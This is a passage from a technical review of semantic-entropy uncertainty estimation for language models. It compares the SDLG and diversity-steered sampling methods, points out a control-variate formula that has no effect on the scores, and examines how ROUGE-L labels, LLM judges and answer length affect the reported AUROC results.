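Park and Cho also use a control variate to reduce the random error that uneven weights cause. This is a second quantity whose exact average is known, and which tends to be too high in the same samples as the estimate. If it comes out above its average, the estimate is probably too high as well, so the software subtracts a multiple of the excess. With the best multiple, the variance falls to 1 − ρ² of what it was, where ρ is the correlation between this quantity and the estimate. A correlation of 0.8 would leave 36% of the variance.

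For semantic entropy, the second quantity is X = −log p(answer). Let w be the self-normalised weights and Y the value of −log p(c) for the cluster of each answer. The printed formula is

H = Σ wY − α Σ w(X − μ), where μ = Σ wX

The first sum is the ordinary weighted entropy, and α is the multiple. But μ is the weighted average of X within the sample, when it should be an average known from outside the sample. Because the weights sum to one, the second sum is μ − μ, which is zero for every sample and every α. For example, if two answers have weights 0.75 and 0.25 and X values 1 and 3, then μ is 1.5 and the second sum is 0.75 × (−0.5) + 0.25 × 1.5 = 0.

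The preprint and the conference version give the same formula. In both, the appendix correctly states that a control variate needs a known average, but then uses the sample average for semantic entropy. Unless the software uses some other average, the control variate leaves every score unchanged. The importance weighting works without this step.

There is no easy repair that keeps X, because its exact average is the entropy over all the strings the model could write, which nobody can compute. The importance weight before self-normalisation does have a known average, which is 1 under the proposal. Park and Cho prefer log probabilities because functions of p/q can be much more erratic.

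### A model that is consistently wrong

With a valid correction, the score estimates the model's semantic entropy, so it also fails to detect errors the model makes confidently. If a model gives a wrong answer a probability of 0.99 and the right answer 0.01, its entropy is 0.06. Steering may well find the right answer, but the weight then reduces its share to about 0.01, so the score stays low.

Leaving out the correction would not solve this. Another model might assign probability 0.99 to the right answer and 0.01 to a wrong one. Its clusters would have the same two probabilities, so its entropy would also be 0.06. If steering produced each meaning half the time, counting the sampled answers without the correction would give both models a score of 0.69, which still would not show which model favors the right answer. Telling them apart requires information from outside the model's answers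 to that question, such as a reference text.

### A model that can be pushed off the right answer

Forcing a token can also lead a model to state something it would almost never have written on its own. The two numbers that matter here are the model's probability for the forced token and the chance that the model keeps the new meaning once the token is in place. The table gives invented values for two models that both answer "Albert Einstein did" when asked who proposed the theory of relativity. SDLG replaces "Einstein" with "Schweitzer". For simplicity, both models always begin with "Albert", and Schweitzer is the only alternative to Einstein.

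| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of "Schweitzer" after "Albert" | 0.002 | 0.20 |
| Chance that the finished answer credits Schweitzer | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Probability of an answer that credits Schweitzer | 0.002 | 0.10 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.01 | 0.33 |

Model A is easy to steer toward Schweitzer but hardly ever names him without steering. Model B is harder to steer but names him in a tenth of its ordinary answers. Without weights, a single steered answer would usually make model A look uncertain, but would leave model B looking certain half the time. With weights, model B correctly gets the higher uncertainty score.

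Aichberger and colleagues call their method a stress test, which fairly describes how it generates answers. But a correctly weighted score counts the result only in proportion to the probability of the forced token. So for model A, the score is almost the same whether the continuation credits Schweitzer or returns to Einstein.

How easily a forced token leads a model to a false answer might still help to predict errors. The connection is not obvious, because a model trained to continue text may complete a false sentence that it would not have begun itself. To test it, researchers would have to compare models or questions where the forced token is equally probable and see whether those that keep the false meaning more often also make more errors. An improvement in AUROC from SDLG is not enough to establish the connection, especially if its approximate weights give unlikely answers too much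 influence.

### A question with several right answers

A valid correction also leaves the score high when a question has several right answers, as the Hubble question does. Park and Cho suggest that a user can reduce this kind of uncertainty by making the question more specific, for example by asking for a method that uses quasars.

Vashurin, Seleznyov and colleagues (2026), in *Specification-Aware Predictive Uncertainty Decomposition*, measure how much such a clarification would help. They define specification uncertainty as the expected fall in uncertainty once the user's intended question is known. Suppose "Who won the race?" is equally likely to refer to either of two races, and the model puts all its probability on a different winner for each. The entropy over the two winners is 0.69, and clarifying the question would remove all of it. If the question could refer to only one race and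 the model gave two possible winners equal probability, the entropy would be the same but clarification would remove none of it.

Vashurin and colleagues tested whether this measure could identify ambiguous questions in AmbigQA, where 1,141 of the 1,971 questions had more than one reading. AUROC here measures how well a score separates ambiguous questions from clear ones, rather than wrong answers from right ones. With two small Gemma models, semantic entropy without clarifications had AUROCs of 0.50 and 0.49, no better than guessing, while specification uncertainty reached 0.66 and 0.67. The difference was much smaller when the researchers compared 1,000 questions with deliberately damaged versions of them. Total entropy then scored 0.73 and 0.76, and specification uncertainty scored 0.78 and 0.77.

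This helps with ambiguous questions, but the Hubble question is clear and has many right answers. A user who would accept any sound method has nothing to clarify, so the answers would still be spread over the sound methods.

### Asking again after showing an answer

Park and Cho also try a different measure for questions with several right answers, using a proxy that Yasin Abbasi Yadkori and colleagues proposed in 2024. The model answers a question, then answers it again after being told that its first reply is one answer to the question. The reasoning is that if a model has learned the range of right answers, seeing one of them should not affect which it gives next. A change suggests that the model has not learned that range and is relying on the answer it was shown.

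Mutual information measures how much the two answers depend on each other:

I = Σ p(c₁, c₂) log [p(c₁, c₂) / (p(c₁) p(c₂))]

Here p(c₁, c₂) is the probability that the first answer falls in cluster c₁ and the second in c₂, and the sum covers all such pairs. If the answers are independent, p(c₁, c₂) equals p(c₁) p(c₂), so every logarithm is zero and I is zero.

Suppose a model's first answer is equally likely to name Cepheid stars or supernovae. The semantic entropy is 0.69 regardless of the model's second answer, but the mutual information depends on it.

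| Second answer | Mutual information |
|---|---|
| Either method with equal chance | 0 |
| The same method 80% of the time | 0.19 |
| Always the same method | 0.69 |
| Always the other method | 0.69 |

The first row shows the proxy's intended result, a low score for a model with two good answers. The last row shows a weakness, since a well-informed model might respond to the hint that it has already given one answer by offering another. It would then score as high as a model that repeats whatever it is shown.

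The proxy doesn't help with the other two cases. A model that always gives the same wrong answer has a mutual information of zero. A model that names Canberra 99% of the time, but always repeats the city it is shown, has a mutual information of only 0.06, because it rarely says Sydney first and so is rarely shown Sydney. Mutual information can never exceed the entropy of the first answer, so this proxy also weights how easily the model can be pushed toward another answer by how often the model produces that answer.

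Park and Cho applied the proxy to eight pairs of answers per question. They weighted each pair by its probability under the model divided by its probability under the steering, and sorted the pairs with an entailment model. They describe this as an illustration of their sampler, not a faithful reproduction of the original method. The table gives the AUROC for detecting wrong answers.

| Question set | Model | Ordinary sampling | Temperature 2 | SDLG | Diversity-steered sampling |
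|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoQA | Llama 3 8B | 0.61 | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| CoQA | LLaDA 8B | 0.51 | 0.54 | – | 0.56 |
| TriviaQA | Llama 3 8B | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.57 | 0.54 |
| TriviaQA | LLaDA 8B | 0.52 | 0.53 | – | 0.55 |
| AmbigQA | Llama 3 8B | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| AmbigQA | LLaDA 8B | 0.53 | 0.51 | – | 0.53 |
| TruthfulQA | Llama 3 8B | 0.58 | 0.57 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| TruthfulQA | LLaDA 8B | 0.60 | 0.67 | – | 0.69 |

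Diversity-steered sampling had the highest average, or tied for it, in seven of the eight rows, but it never led the next-best method by more than 0.02. The reported spread of its results was between 0.05 and 0.08. Park and Cho call the gains modest and suggest that clustering errors may add noise. In every row, semantic entropy computed from the same sampler detected errors better, though with different settings.

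The small sample size may be another reason. When eight equally weighted pairs all have different first answers and different second answers, the formula gives log 8, or 2.08, whether or not the answers depend on each other. A question with many good answers could therefore score high because eight pairs are too few. The proxy should have been most useful on AmbigQA, where many questions have several acceptable answers. But steering did not improve on ordinary sampling there for either model, and every result was close to guessing.

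## What the developers' experiments found

In their main experiments, the developers of SDLG and of diversity-steered sampling compute semantic entropy from steered answers and from the same number of ordinary ones, then compare how well the two estimates detect wrong answers. Both teams report that steering helps on average, but disagree about which question sets benefit.

### The question sets

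Aichberger and colleagues used three sets of questions with reference answers. Park and Cho used smaller selections from the same three and added AmbigQA.

| Question set | What the model has to do | Typical answer | Questions in the SDLG tests | Questions in Park and Cho's tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | Answer from memory questions that invite a common misconception | A whole sentence | Over 800 | 800 |
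| CoQA | Answer questions from a conversation about a supplied passage | A few words | Almost 8,000 | 907, with shorter passages |
| TriviaQA | Answer trivia questions from memory | A name or short phrase | About 8,000 | 1,000 |
| AmbigQA | Answer questions that often have more than one reading | A short phrase | – | A light version of the validation set |

AmbigQA questions often have several acceptable answers, so Park and Cho expected high semantic entropy there.

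### How an answer gets its label

To compute an AUROC, the researchers have to label each answer right or wrong. Both teams do this with ROUGE-L, a word-overlap score between the answer and a reference answer. The calculation finds the longest sequence of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, even if other words come between them. Precision is the length of that sequence divided by the number of words in the answer, and recall is its length divided by the number of words in the reference. The score combines the two:

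ROUGE-L = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

For example, "The capital is Canberra" shares one word with the reference answer "Canberra". Precision is 1/4 and recall is 1, so the score is 0.4. With the threshold of 0.5 in the main SDLG results, this right answer counts as wrong. With Park and Cho's threshold of 0.3, it counts as right. (Their text defines a correct answer as one that scores below 0.3, which is presumably a slip.)

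If a question has several reference answers, both teams take the highest score. TruthfulQA also lists false reference answers, and Aichberger and colleagues subtract the answer's highest score against those. Park and Cho don't mention a subtraction. The table applies both rules to an invented question whose true references are "The capital is Canberra" and "I have no comment", and whose false reference is "The capital is Sydney".

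| Answer | Best score with a true reference | Score with the false reference | Difference | Label in the SDLG tests | Label without the subtraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The capital is Canberra | 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 | Wrong | Right |
| The capital is Sydney | 0.75 | 1 | −0.25 | Wrong | Right |
| I have no comment | 1 | 0 | 1 | Right | Right |

The same answers can therefore get different labels in the two studies. "I have no comment" counts as correct for some TruthfulQA questions, including the one about Ted Cruz's secret identity. If many of the answers counted as correct are stock replies like this, the AUROC in the SDLG tests partly measures how well a score separates stock replies from ordinary sentences.

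### Two separate gains in the SDLG results

In their June 2024 preprint, Aichberger and colleagues tested four OPT models, with 2.7, 6.7, 13 and 30 billion parameters. Each model generated a first answer using beam search with five beams. The researchers labelled this answer right or wrong and included it in the ten outputs used to compute each uncertainty score.

The researchers compared SDLG with ordinary sampling and diverse beam search, and with three scores that do not group answers by meaning: entropy over wordings with length normalisation, the same entropy without it, and SAR (Shifting Attention to Relevance), which gives more weight to the tokens that matter most to the meaning. For each question set, they chose the best of five temperatures for ordinary sampling and the best of three penalties for diverse beam search. They did not tune SDLG in this way, so the tuning favoured the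 other two methods.

The table shows the AUROC averaged over the four models, with a ROUGE-L threshold of 0.5. The corrected estimator weights each meaning by its share, whereas the original weights all meanings equally.

| Method | TruthfulQA | CoQA | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy over wordings | 0.570 | 0.698 | 0.806 |
| Length-normalised entropy over wordings | 0.511 | 0.725 | 0.791 |
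| SAR | 0.615 | 0.743 | 0.806 |
| Semantic entropy, original estimator, ordinary sampling | 0.452 | 0.736 | 0.806 |
| Semantic entropy, corrected estimator, ordinary sampling | 0.847 | 0.758 | 0.824 |
| Semantic entropy, corrected estimator, diverse beam search | 0.733 | 0.711 | 0.827 |
| Semantic entropy, corrected estimator, SDLG | 0.921 | 0.758 | 0.831 |

Correcting the estimator while keeping ordinary sampling raised the average AUROC by about 0.39 on TruthfulQA and by 0.02 on both TriviaQA and CoQA. Switching from ordinary sampling to SDLG then added 0.07 on TruthfulQA, 0.01 on TriviaQA and nothing on CoQA. More than four fifths of the total improvement on TruthfulQA therefore came from the corrected formula, which anyone can use with ordinary sampling.

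The original estimator did worse than guessing on TruthfulQA, so it tended to give wrong answers lower uncertainty scores than right ones. Aichberger and colleagues don't explain why it failed so badly only on this set. A single rare meaning can greatly raise the estimator's score when the model is nearly certain, and this may have happened more often with answers that counted as right.

In the preprint's main results, SDLG outperformed every earlier method in its original form. Ordinary sampling with the corrected estimator did slightly better than SDLG on CoQA with the 6.7-billion-parameter model, with an AUROC of 0.764 against 0.759. Aichberger and colleagues' claim in the abstract of the conference version that SDLG "consistently outperforms existing methods" is therefore not quite true if sampling with the corrected estimator is included.

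The gain from steering was more consistent on the other two sets. Across the four models, it ranged from 0.06 to 0.10 on TruthfulQA and from 0.005 to 0.009 on TriviaQA. The preprint gives no error bars. All four models also answered the same questions, so their agreement is weaker evidence than four independent tests would be. On TriviaQA, diverse beam search came within 0.004 of SDLG on average, although it penalizes repeated words rather than repeated meanings.

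The preprint also contains two different sets of TruthfulQA figures for the same threshold. For ordinary sampling with the corrected estimator and the smallest model, the main table has 0.846 and the appendix has 0.860. The largest discrepancy is for SAR with the 30-billion-parameter model, at 0.517 in one and 0.637 in the other. With the appendix figures, the average gain from steering on TruthfulQA is about 0.06 instead of 0.07.

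### How the gain changes with the labels

Aichberger and colleagues repeated the comparison with two other ways of labelling answers, ROUGE-1 and BLEURT. ROUGE-1, which counts shared words regardless of order, gave nearly the same results as ROUGE-L. BLEURT is a trained model that rates how well an answer matches a reference.

With BLEURT and a threshold of 0.5, the average gain from steering on TruthfulQA was less than 0.01, and with the smallest model SDLG did slightly worse than ordinary sampling (0.772 against 0.781). With a threshold of 1, the average gain was again about 0.07. The gain on TruthfulQA therefore depends on how strictly the researchers define a right answer.

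On TriviaQA, the gain was larger under some alternative labels, reaching about 0.02 when an answer needed a ROUGE-L score of 1 to count as correct and a similar level with a BLEURT threshold of 0.5. On CoQA, the gain stayed below 0.01 for every model at thresholds of 0.5 and 1, whichever measure was used to label the answers.

### More clusters without better detection

On CoQA, SDLG and ordinary sampling had the same average AUROC, 0.758, with ten outputs. This is surprising because SDLG produced more varied answers. Its answers formed 19% more meaning clusters than those from ordinary sampling at its best temperature after two outputs, and 74% more after ten.

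One possible explanation is that SDLG found extra clusters for both right and wrong answers. On CoQA, Kuhn and colleagues found an average of 1.27 clusters for right answers and 1.77 for wrong ones. If steering raised both averages by 74%, they would become 2.21 and 3.08. The scores would be higher, but the order of the questions, and therefore the AUROC, could stay the same.

The new clusters may also have little weight in the estimate. If ten ordinary answers have the same meaning and SDLG adds a second meaning with 0.02 of the total weight, the semantic entropy rises only from 0 to 0.10.

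Some of the new clusters may repeat meanings already found. SDLG almost never produces the same text twice, so the entailment model has more wordings to compare and more chances to wrongly split one meaning into two clusters. Ordinary sampling often repeats an answer word for word, and identical answers are easy to cluster correctly.

The preprint doesn't report cluster counts separately for right and wrong answers, or the weights of the added clusters, so readers can't tell which explanation matters most. In any case, the number of clusters is a poor measure of error detection, because a method can find many more meanings without helping users tell which answers to distrust.

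### Fewer outputs and less computation

Steering could still be useful if it reached the same AUROC with fewer answers. Aichberger and colleagues report that adding one SDLG output to the first answer usually works better than using up to ten outputs from other methods. They describe SDLG's performance on CoQA as already strong with that one additional output.

The claim that SDLG beats a rival's ten-output result with a single steered answer depends on which rival is meant. On CoQA, SDLG and ordinary sampling with the corrected estimator tied on average AUROC at ten outputs. If SDLG had already beaten that rival's result with one steered answer, its AUROC must have stopped rising or fallen slightly as it added eight more. The original estimator would be easier to beat, because its average AUROC on CoQA was only 0.736.

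Two answers may also be enough to give a useful score because the practical score in the SDLG experiments rises as the total probability of the answers falls. It therefore reflects the probability the model assigned to its first answer, even if the steered answer has the same meaning.

SDLG also needed less computation than ordinary sampling to produce the same number of outputs. On average, it used at least 15% fewer arithmetic operations on TruthfulQA, 33% fewer on CoQA and 21% fewer on TriviaQA. It saves computation by reusing the start of the first answer. If SDLG replaces the sixth token of a ten-token answer, the model generates about four new tokens instead of ten. Running the entailment model to rank the replacements takes some computation, but that model is much smaller than the language model.

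These percentages are based on operation counts, not on how long a user waits. Aichberger and colleagues report that the advantage grows with the number of outputs, the length of the texts and the size of the language model. The average reduction doesn't depend on answer length alone, since TruthfulQA has the longest answers but the smallest reduction. The largest is on CoQA, where the model must process a passage before answering.

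### Diversity-steered sampling in left-to-right models

Park and Cho collected 16 answers per question and tested three left-to-right models: OPT 6.7B, OPT 13B, and Llama 3 8B Instruct. They left OPT 6.7B out of the AmbigQA test because many of its answers were nonsensical. This left 11 combinations of a model and a question set.

Park and Cho compared their method with ordinary sampling at temperatures of 1 and 2, diverse beam search, and their own reimplementation of SDLG. They used the same procedure to estimate semantic entropy for every method, including the importance weights. Diverse beam search doesn't draw its answers at random, so it has no proposal distribution, and Park and Cho don't explain how they weighted its answers.

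The table averages their AUROCs over the models tested on each set.

| Question set | Ordinary sampling | Temperature 2 | Diverse beam search | SDLG, reimplemented | Diversity-steered sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoQA | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.76 |
| TriviaQA | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| AmbigQA | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.77 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.85 |
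| All 11 combinations | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.81 |

Diversity-steered sampling had a higher AUROC than ordinary sampling in all 11 combinations, by an average of about 0.09. Its average lead over SDLG was about 0.03, and it beat SDLG in nine of the 11. It had the highest AUROC of all the methods, or tied for the highest, in eight.

The experiments did not tune ordinary sampling. A temperature of 2 raised the AUROC for the smaller OPT model on CoQA from 0.59 to 0.69, but lowered it for Llama on AmbigQA from 0.70 to 0.55. If ordinary sampling used the better of the two temperatures for each combination of model and dataset, the average lead of diversity-steered sampling would fall from 0.09 to 0.07. A user would need a set of labelled questions to find the better temperature in advance.

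On average, Park and Cho's method led ordinary sampling by 0.11 on TriviaQA and by about 0.10 on both CoQA and AmbigQA, and it led SDLG by about 0.03 on every set. These averages don't support their conclusion that the advantage is clearer on CoQA and AmbigQA than on TriviaQA, where the answers are short and unambiguous. If new meanings were the main source of the gain, one would expect AmbigQA to benefit most.

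The developers found the same trends at thresholds of 0.1 and 0.5 as at 0.3. They also used the Spearman correlation, which needs no threshold, to measure how closely the ranking by uncertainty matched the ranking by ROUGE-L. With their method, this correlation was on average 5% higher than with diverse beam search and 6% higher than with SDLG.

### How certain the differences are

Park and Cho computed each AUROC on five subsamples of 200 questions and reported the mean and standard deviation. The standard deviations for the left-to-right models range from 0.02 to 0.11, which is large compared with many of the differences in AUROC.

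On CoQA with Llama, diversity-steered sampling had an AUROC of 0.77 ± 0.02, against 0.68 ± 0.03 for ordinary sampling, so their ranges don't overlap. On TruthfulQA with the same model, the figures were 0.89 ± 0.02 and 0.88 ± 0.04, which is no clear difference. The ranges for these two methods are separate in five of the 11 combinations. The ranges for diversity-steered sampling and SDLG overlap or touch in all 11.

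One method can be better than another even if their ranges overlap. All the methods used the same questions, so an unusually hard subsample could lower every AUROC without changing the differences between them. A better test would measure how much the difference between two methods varies across subsamples, but Park and Cho don't report this.

The subsamples also aren't fully independent. Five subsamples of 200 contain 1,000 questions, but the CoQA test had only 907 and the TruthfulQA test had 800, so some questions must appear in more than one subsample. Shared questions tend to make the subsamples look more alike than new ones would.

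The lead over ordinary sampling is large and consistent enough that chance probably doesn't explain all of it. The lead over SDLG is less certain. It appeared in most combinations, but these share models and questions, and the comparison depends on how well the reimplementation works.

### Results with a diffusion model

LLaDA 8B Instruct fills in blanks instead of writing from left to right, so Park and Cho could compare their method only with ordinary sampling at two temperatures.

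| Question set | Ordinary sampling | Temperature 2 | Diversity-steered sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoQA | 0.78 ± 0.02 | 0.81 ± 0.05 | 0.81 ± 0.04 |
| TriviaQA | 0.81 ± 0.11 | 0.83 ± 0.05 | 0.86 ± 0.04 |
| AmbigQA | 0.70 ± 0.09 | 0.71 ± 0.08 | 0.76 ± 0.03 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.85 ± 0.04 | 0.89 ± 0.04 | 0.94 ± 0.02 |

The average gain over ordinary sampling was about 0.06, and raising the temperature to 2 gave about half of that. TruthfulQA was the only dataset where the gain was larger than the two deviations combined. These results suggest that the steering rule carries over to a different type of model, although one diffusion model is limited evidence for a general claim.

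### What the experiments leave out

Park and Cho drew 16 answers with every method but didn't keep the amount of computation equal. Ordinary sampling could draw more answers in the time diversity-steered sampling takes, and so miss fewer meanings. The published AUROCs don't show which method is better for a fixed amount of computation or waiting time.

The effective sample size stayed above 40% of the number of answers, but this doesn't show whether the weights improved error detection. An ablation would show this, because it removes one part of a method at a time and measures what changes. The conference paper announces ablations for semantic entropy, but its appendices contain none.

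Two comparisons would be especially useful. Running the method without importance weights would show whether a faithful estimate of the model's entropy detects errors better than an inflated one. Running it with a fixed steering strength would show whether the automatic adjustments matter, particularly since the strengths Park and Cho plot are low.

### Why the two papers disagree about SDLG on CoQA

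Aichberger and colleagues found no average gain from SDLG on CoQA, but Park and Cho found a clear one. Both teams tested the OPT models with 6.7 and 13 billion parameters, so the table averages results over those two models. The table uses the corrected estimator for the SDLG preprint.

| Question set | Ordinary sampling, SDLG preprint | SDLG, SDLG preprint | Ordinary sampling, Park and Cho | SDLG, Park and Cho |
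|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoQA | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.65 | 0.72 |
| TriviaQA | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.69 | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.84 | 0.92 | 0.77 | 0.80 |

On CoQA, SDLG did somewhat worse in Park and Cho's experiments than in its developers' experiments. Its advantage appeared because ordinary sampling did much worse still. In the preprint, SDLG's gain was largest on TruthfulQA and almost zero on TriviaQA, while Park and Cho found the reverse.

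Park and Cho suspect that their simplified way of matching tokens between the language model and the entailment model hurt SDLG's results. They turn each of the language model's tokens into text and split that text again with the entailment model's vocabulary. This simplification could only make SDLG look worse, so it can't explain why SDLG gained more on CoQA than in the original experiments. It should also matter little for OPT, which according to Aichberger and colleagues shares a vocabulary with the entailment model.

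Temperature is a more likely cause. The preprint compares SDLG with ordinary sampling at the best of five temperatures, but Park and Cho's ordinary sampling uses a temperature of 1. When they raised it to 2, the average for the two OPT models on CoQA went from 0.65 to 0.73, slightly above SDLG's 0.72. With Llama included, temperature 2 and SDLG had the same average on CoQA. So in both papers, SDLG does no better on CoQA than ordinary sampling at a suitable temperature.

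Temperature doesn't explain the gap on TriviaQA, where raising it to 2 didn't help the OPT models on average. How the two teams computed entropy may matter more there. Park and Cho give every ordinary answer sampled at a temperature of 1 the same weight, so the score depends only on how many answers fall into each cluster. The preprint's score for ordinary sampling also uses the model's probability for each answer. If those probabilities help detect errors, SDLG would gain more in Park and Cho's comparison, because its weights use token probabilities and their ordinary baseline doesn't.

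The prompts and labels differ as well. Park and Cho asked the models to answer CoQA questions in one sentence, which encourages answers longer than the references, which are only a few words. Longer answers can be worded in more ways, and they get lower ROUGE-L scores against a short reference even when they are right. Neither team varied these choices one at a time, so we can't tell from the published results how much each contributes to the disagreement.

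## Whether the gains survive better labels and cheaper rivals

Few independent tests exist that could help settle why the two teams disagree about SDLG on CoQA. The closest is Park and Cho's test of SDLG, but they developed a rival method. Larger comparisons of uncertainty scores tend to leave out steered sampling. *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* (Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2025) compares 14 scores but does not include SDLG, even though the same four researchers developed it. Hoche and colleagues cite Park and Cho's method but do not include it in their main results.

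One practical reason may be that each steered method would need its own answers for every model and question, because steering controls how the answers are generated. A benchmark can compute many other scores from a single set of answers, which is how *OpenHalDet* (2026), a benchmark of hallucination detectors, computes semantic entropy.

The developers' results also come from fairly old and small models. The largest is a 30-billion-parameter OPT model from 2022. Neither team tested a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers, and the later comparisons don't include one either. Such models would probably be difficult for both methods. If a model reasons for several hundred tokens before naming Canberra, SDLG has hundreds of positions to choose from, but few of them affect which city the model names. Diversity-steered sampling would mostly push the reasoning away from the reasoning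 in earlier samples, when only the conclusion matters.

However, other researchers have tested the labels and clustering that the developers' results depend on. They have also tested scores that need less computation and might make steering unnecessary.

### Right answers that ROUGE-L marks wrong

Both teams used ROUGE-L to decide which answers were right. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) shows how this can mark a correct answer wrong. Asked when *Pride and Prejudice* was written, a model replies "Pride and Prejudice was written by Jane Austen and published in 1813." The reference answer is "1813". The two texts share one word, so precision is 1/12, recall is 1, and the ROUGE-L score is 0.15. That score is below both Park and Cho's threshold of 0.3 and the threshold of 0.5 in the main SDLG results.

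A correct answer of n words that contains a one-word reference always scores 2/(n + 1). A threshold of 0.3 rejects every such answer with six or more words, and a threshold of 0.5 rejects those with four or more. Ielanskyi and colleagues found that most reference answers in the usual question sets have only one or two words.

ROUGE-L can also mark wrong answers as correct. In another example from *The Illusion of Progress*, the model's answer for the length of a television season is "23 episodes" and the reference answer is "24 episodes". The score is 0.5, so the wrong answer passes at a threshold of 0.3. In a third example, the answer "Elevation" scores zero because the reference answer is "Relief", a different word for the same feature of a map.

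The researchers labeled each answer in two ways, with ROUGE-L and by having GPT-4o mini, a small commercial language model, judge it against the reference. They tested Mistral-7B on NQ-Open, which consists of questions people typed into Google. When the prompt contained no example answers, 7.8% of the model's answers counted as correct under ROUGE-L and 39.0% under GPT-4o mini, so at least 31% of the answers received different labels. Adding five short example answers to the prompt narrowed the gap, with 20.9% correct under ROUGE-L and 35.8% under GPT-4o mini, presumably because Mistral-7B then copied their brief format.

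Human annotators who reviewed 200 of these answers agreed with 74% of the judge's "wrong" verdicts but only 40% of ROUGE-L's. The researchers chose the sample to highlight disagreements between the two methods, so these percentages don't show how often either one is wrong in general.

### How the ranking changes with a model as judge

*The Illusion of Progress* recomputed the AUROC of existing detectors on NQ-Open, TriviaQA and SQuAD with both kinds of label. The table gives averages over the three datasets for prompts without examples. Perplexity here is a score based on the length-normalised probability of one answer, and EigenScore measures how much the model's internal representations vary across sampled answers.

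| Score | Llama 3.1 8B, ROUGE-L | Llama 3.1 8B, judge | Mistral-7B, ROUGE-L | Mistral-7B, judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.751 | 0.760 | 0.782 | 0.712 |
| Perplexity | 0.715 | 0.725 | 0.737 | 0.570 |
| EigenScore | 0.763 | 0.686 | 0.817 | 0.656 |
| Number of tokens in the answer | 0.790 | 0.643 | 0.908 | 0.644 |

Answer length is the best detector for both models when ROUGE-L labels the answers, but semantic entropy is best when the judge labels them. The paper's most quoted figure, a drop of up to 45.9%, overstates the change. It is the fall in perplexity's AUROC on one question set, from 0.852 to 0.584, divided by the lower value. Relative to the original AUROC, the drop is 31%.

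Semantic entropy computed from ordinary answers held up better than its rivals in these results, which supports the measure that steered sampling tries to improve. The results don't show whether steered answers give a better estimate of semantic entropy than ordinary ones. The most relevant evidence is still the preprint's own check with BLEURT labels, where SDLG's gain on TruthfulQA nearly disappeared at one threshold and returned at another.

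The model judge in these tests counted a refusal to answer as wrong. If a judge with this rule graded TruthfulQA answers, many stock replies such as "I have no comment" would change from right to wrong. Those replies may have helped SDLG in the preprint.

Judges are also inconsistent, and Ielanskyi and colleagues separate two consequences of that. If a judge flips each label at random with probability p, the measured AUROC becomes

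AUROC × (1 − 2p) + p

If 10% of the labels were flipped at random, scores of 0.80 and 0.75 would shrink to 0.74 and 0.70, but their order would stay the same given enough questions. These figures are exact when right and wrong answers are equally common. Label errors that depend on the answer are more harmful because they can favour one uncertainty score over another. On CoQA and SQuAD, the ranking of uncertainty scores differed between word-overlap labels and judges' labels.

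The researchers then tested how much choosing favourable labels could improve a method's apparent rank. When they averaged over several judges, semantic entropy with length normalisation finished in the top three in 56% of the tests, and choosing favourable labels raised this to 67%. For answer length, the share rose from 31% to 56%. They recommend averaging results over several judges and prompts. With a single judge, the standard deviation of a method's average AUROC could reach 0.04, more than Park and Cho's average lead over SDLG. Using four judges roughly halved this deviation.

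### Why answer length can inflate a score

Suppose a model answers 100 questions correctly, half with one word and half with a ten-word sentence. If every reference answer is one word, ROUGE-L will mark all the sentences wrong. An uncertainty score that counts words would have an AUROC of 1, although the model made no errors.

*Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (2025) explains that when the labels and the uncertainty score share a bias, the AUROC is off in a consistent direction, so testing more questions doesn't correct the error. Length bias is the clearest example, but the paper suggests that a judge and a model's stated confidence could share other biases, such as a preference for a certain writing style.

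In *The Illusion of Progress*, semantic entropy correlated with answer length, at 0.44 for the Llama model and 0.63 for Mistral. Steering could strengthen this link, because a longer answer gives SDLG more tokens to replace and the entailment model more wordings to distinguish. The practical score in the SDLG experiments also rises as the total probability of the answers falls, and longer answers are less probable unless the software normalises for length. These links don't prove that length produced the reported gains. Comparing steered and ordinary sampling on answers of similar length would show how much of the difference remains.

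Answer length also helps somewhat to predict errors, since wrong answers tend to be longer even when a judge assigns the labels. With five examples in the prompt, the average length of ten sampled answers reached an AUROC of 0.713 for Mistral, close to the 0.732 of semantic entropy. The gap was wider for the Llama model, at 0.721 against 0.773.

*How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) found that how well length detects hallucinations depends on the task. With Llama 2 13B Chat, the number of tokens detected them better than the probability of the answer on two of four benchmarks (0.75 against 0.63, and 0.87 against 0.76) and worse on the other two. Any new method should at least beat a word count, but the main results for the two steered methods don't include that comparison.

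### How clustering errors create and hide meanings

Better labels would not fix errors in the clustering step. Suppose a model is certain that Australia's capital is Canberra and gives ten answers, six of which read "Canberra" and four "The capital city of Australia is Canberra". If the entailment model puts the two wordings in separate clusters, the semantic entropy is 0.67 when it should be zero. Clustering errors can also make the entropy too low. If six answers name Canberra and four name Sydney, but the clustering step groups all ten together, the entropy is zero instead of 0.67.

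Different tools tend to make different errors. When Hoche and colleagues compared full sentences such as "The capital of France is Paris." with the bare answer "Paris", entailment models gave an average similarity of only 0.27. A general-purpose embedding model made the opposite mistake, giving an average similarity of 0.91 to a correct answer and a version of it with the key fact changed. Embeddings can still work if the software limits how spread out a cluster may become. *Embedding Semantic Entropy* (Raveendran, Baskarakurukkal and colleagues, 2026) does this by rejecting any grouping in which a cluster's members lie too far from its most central answer.

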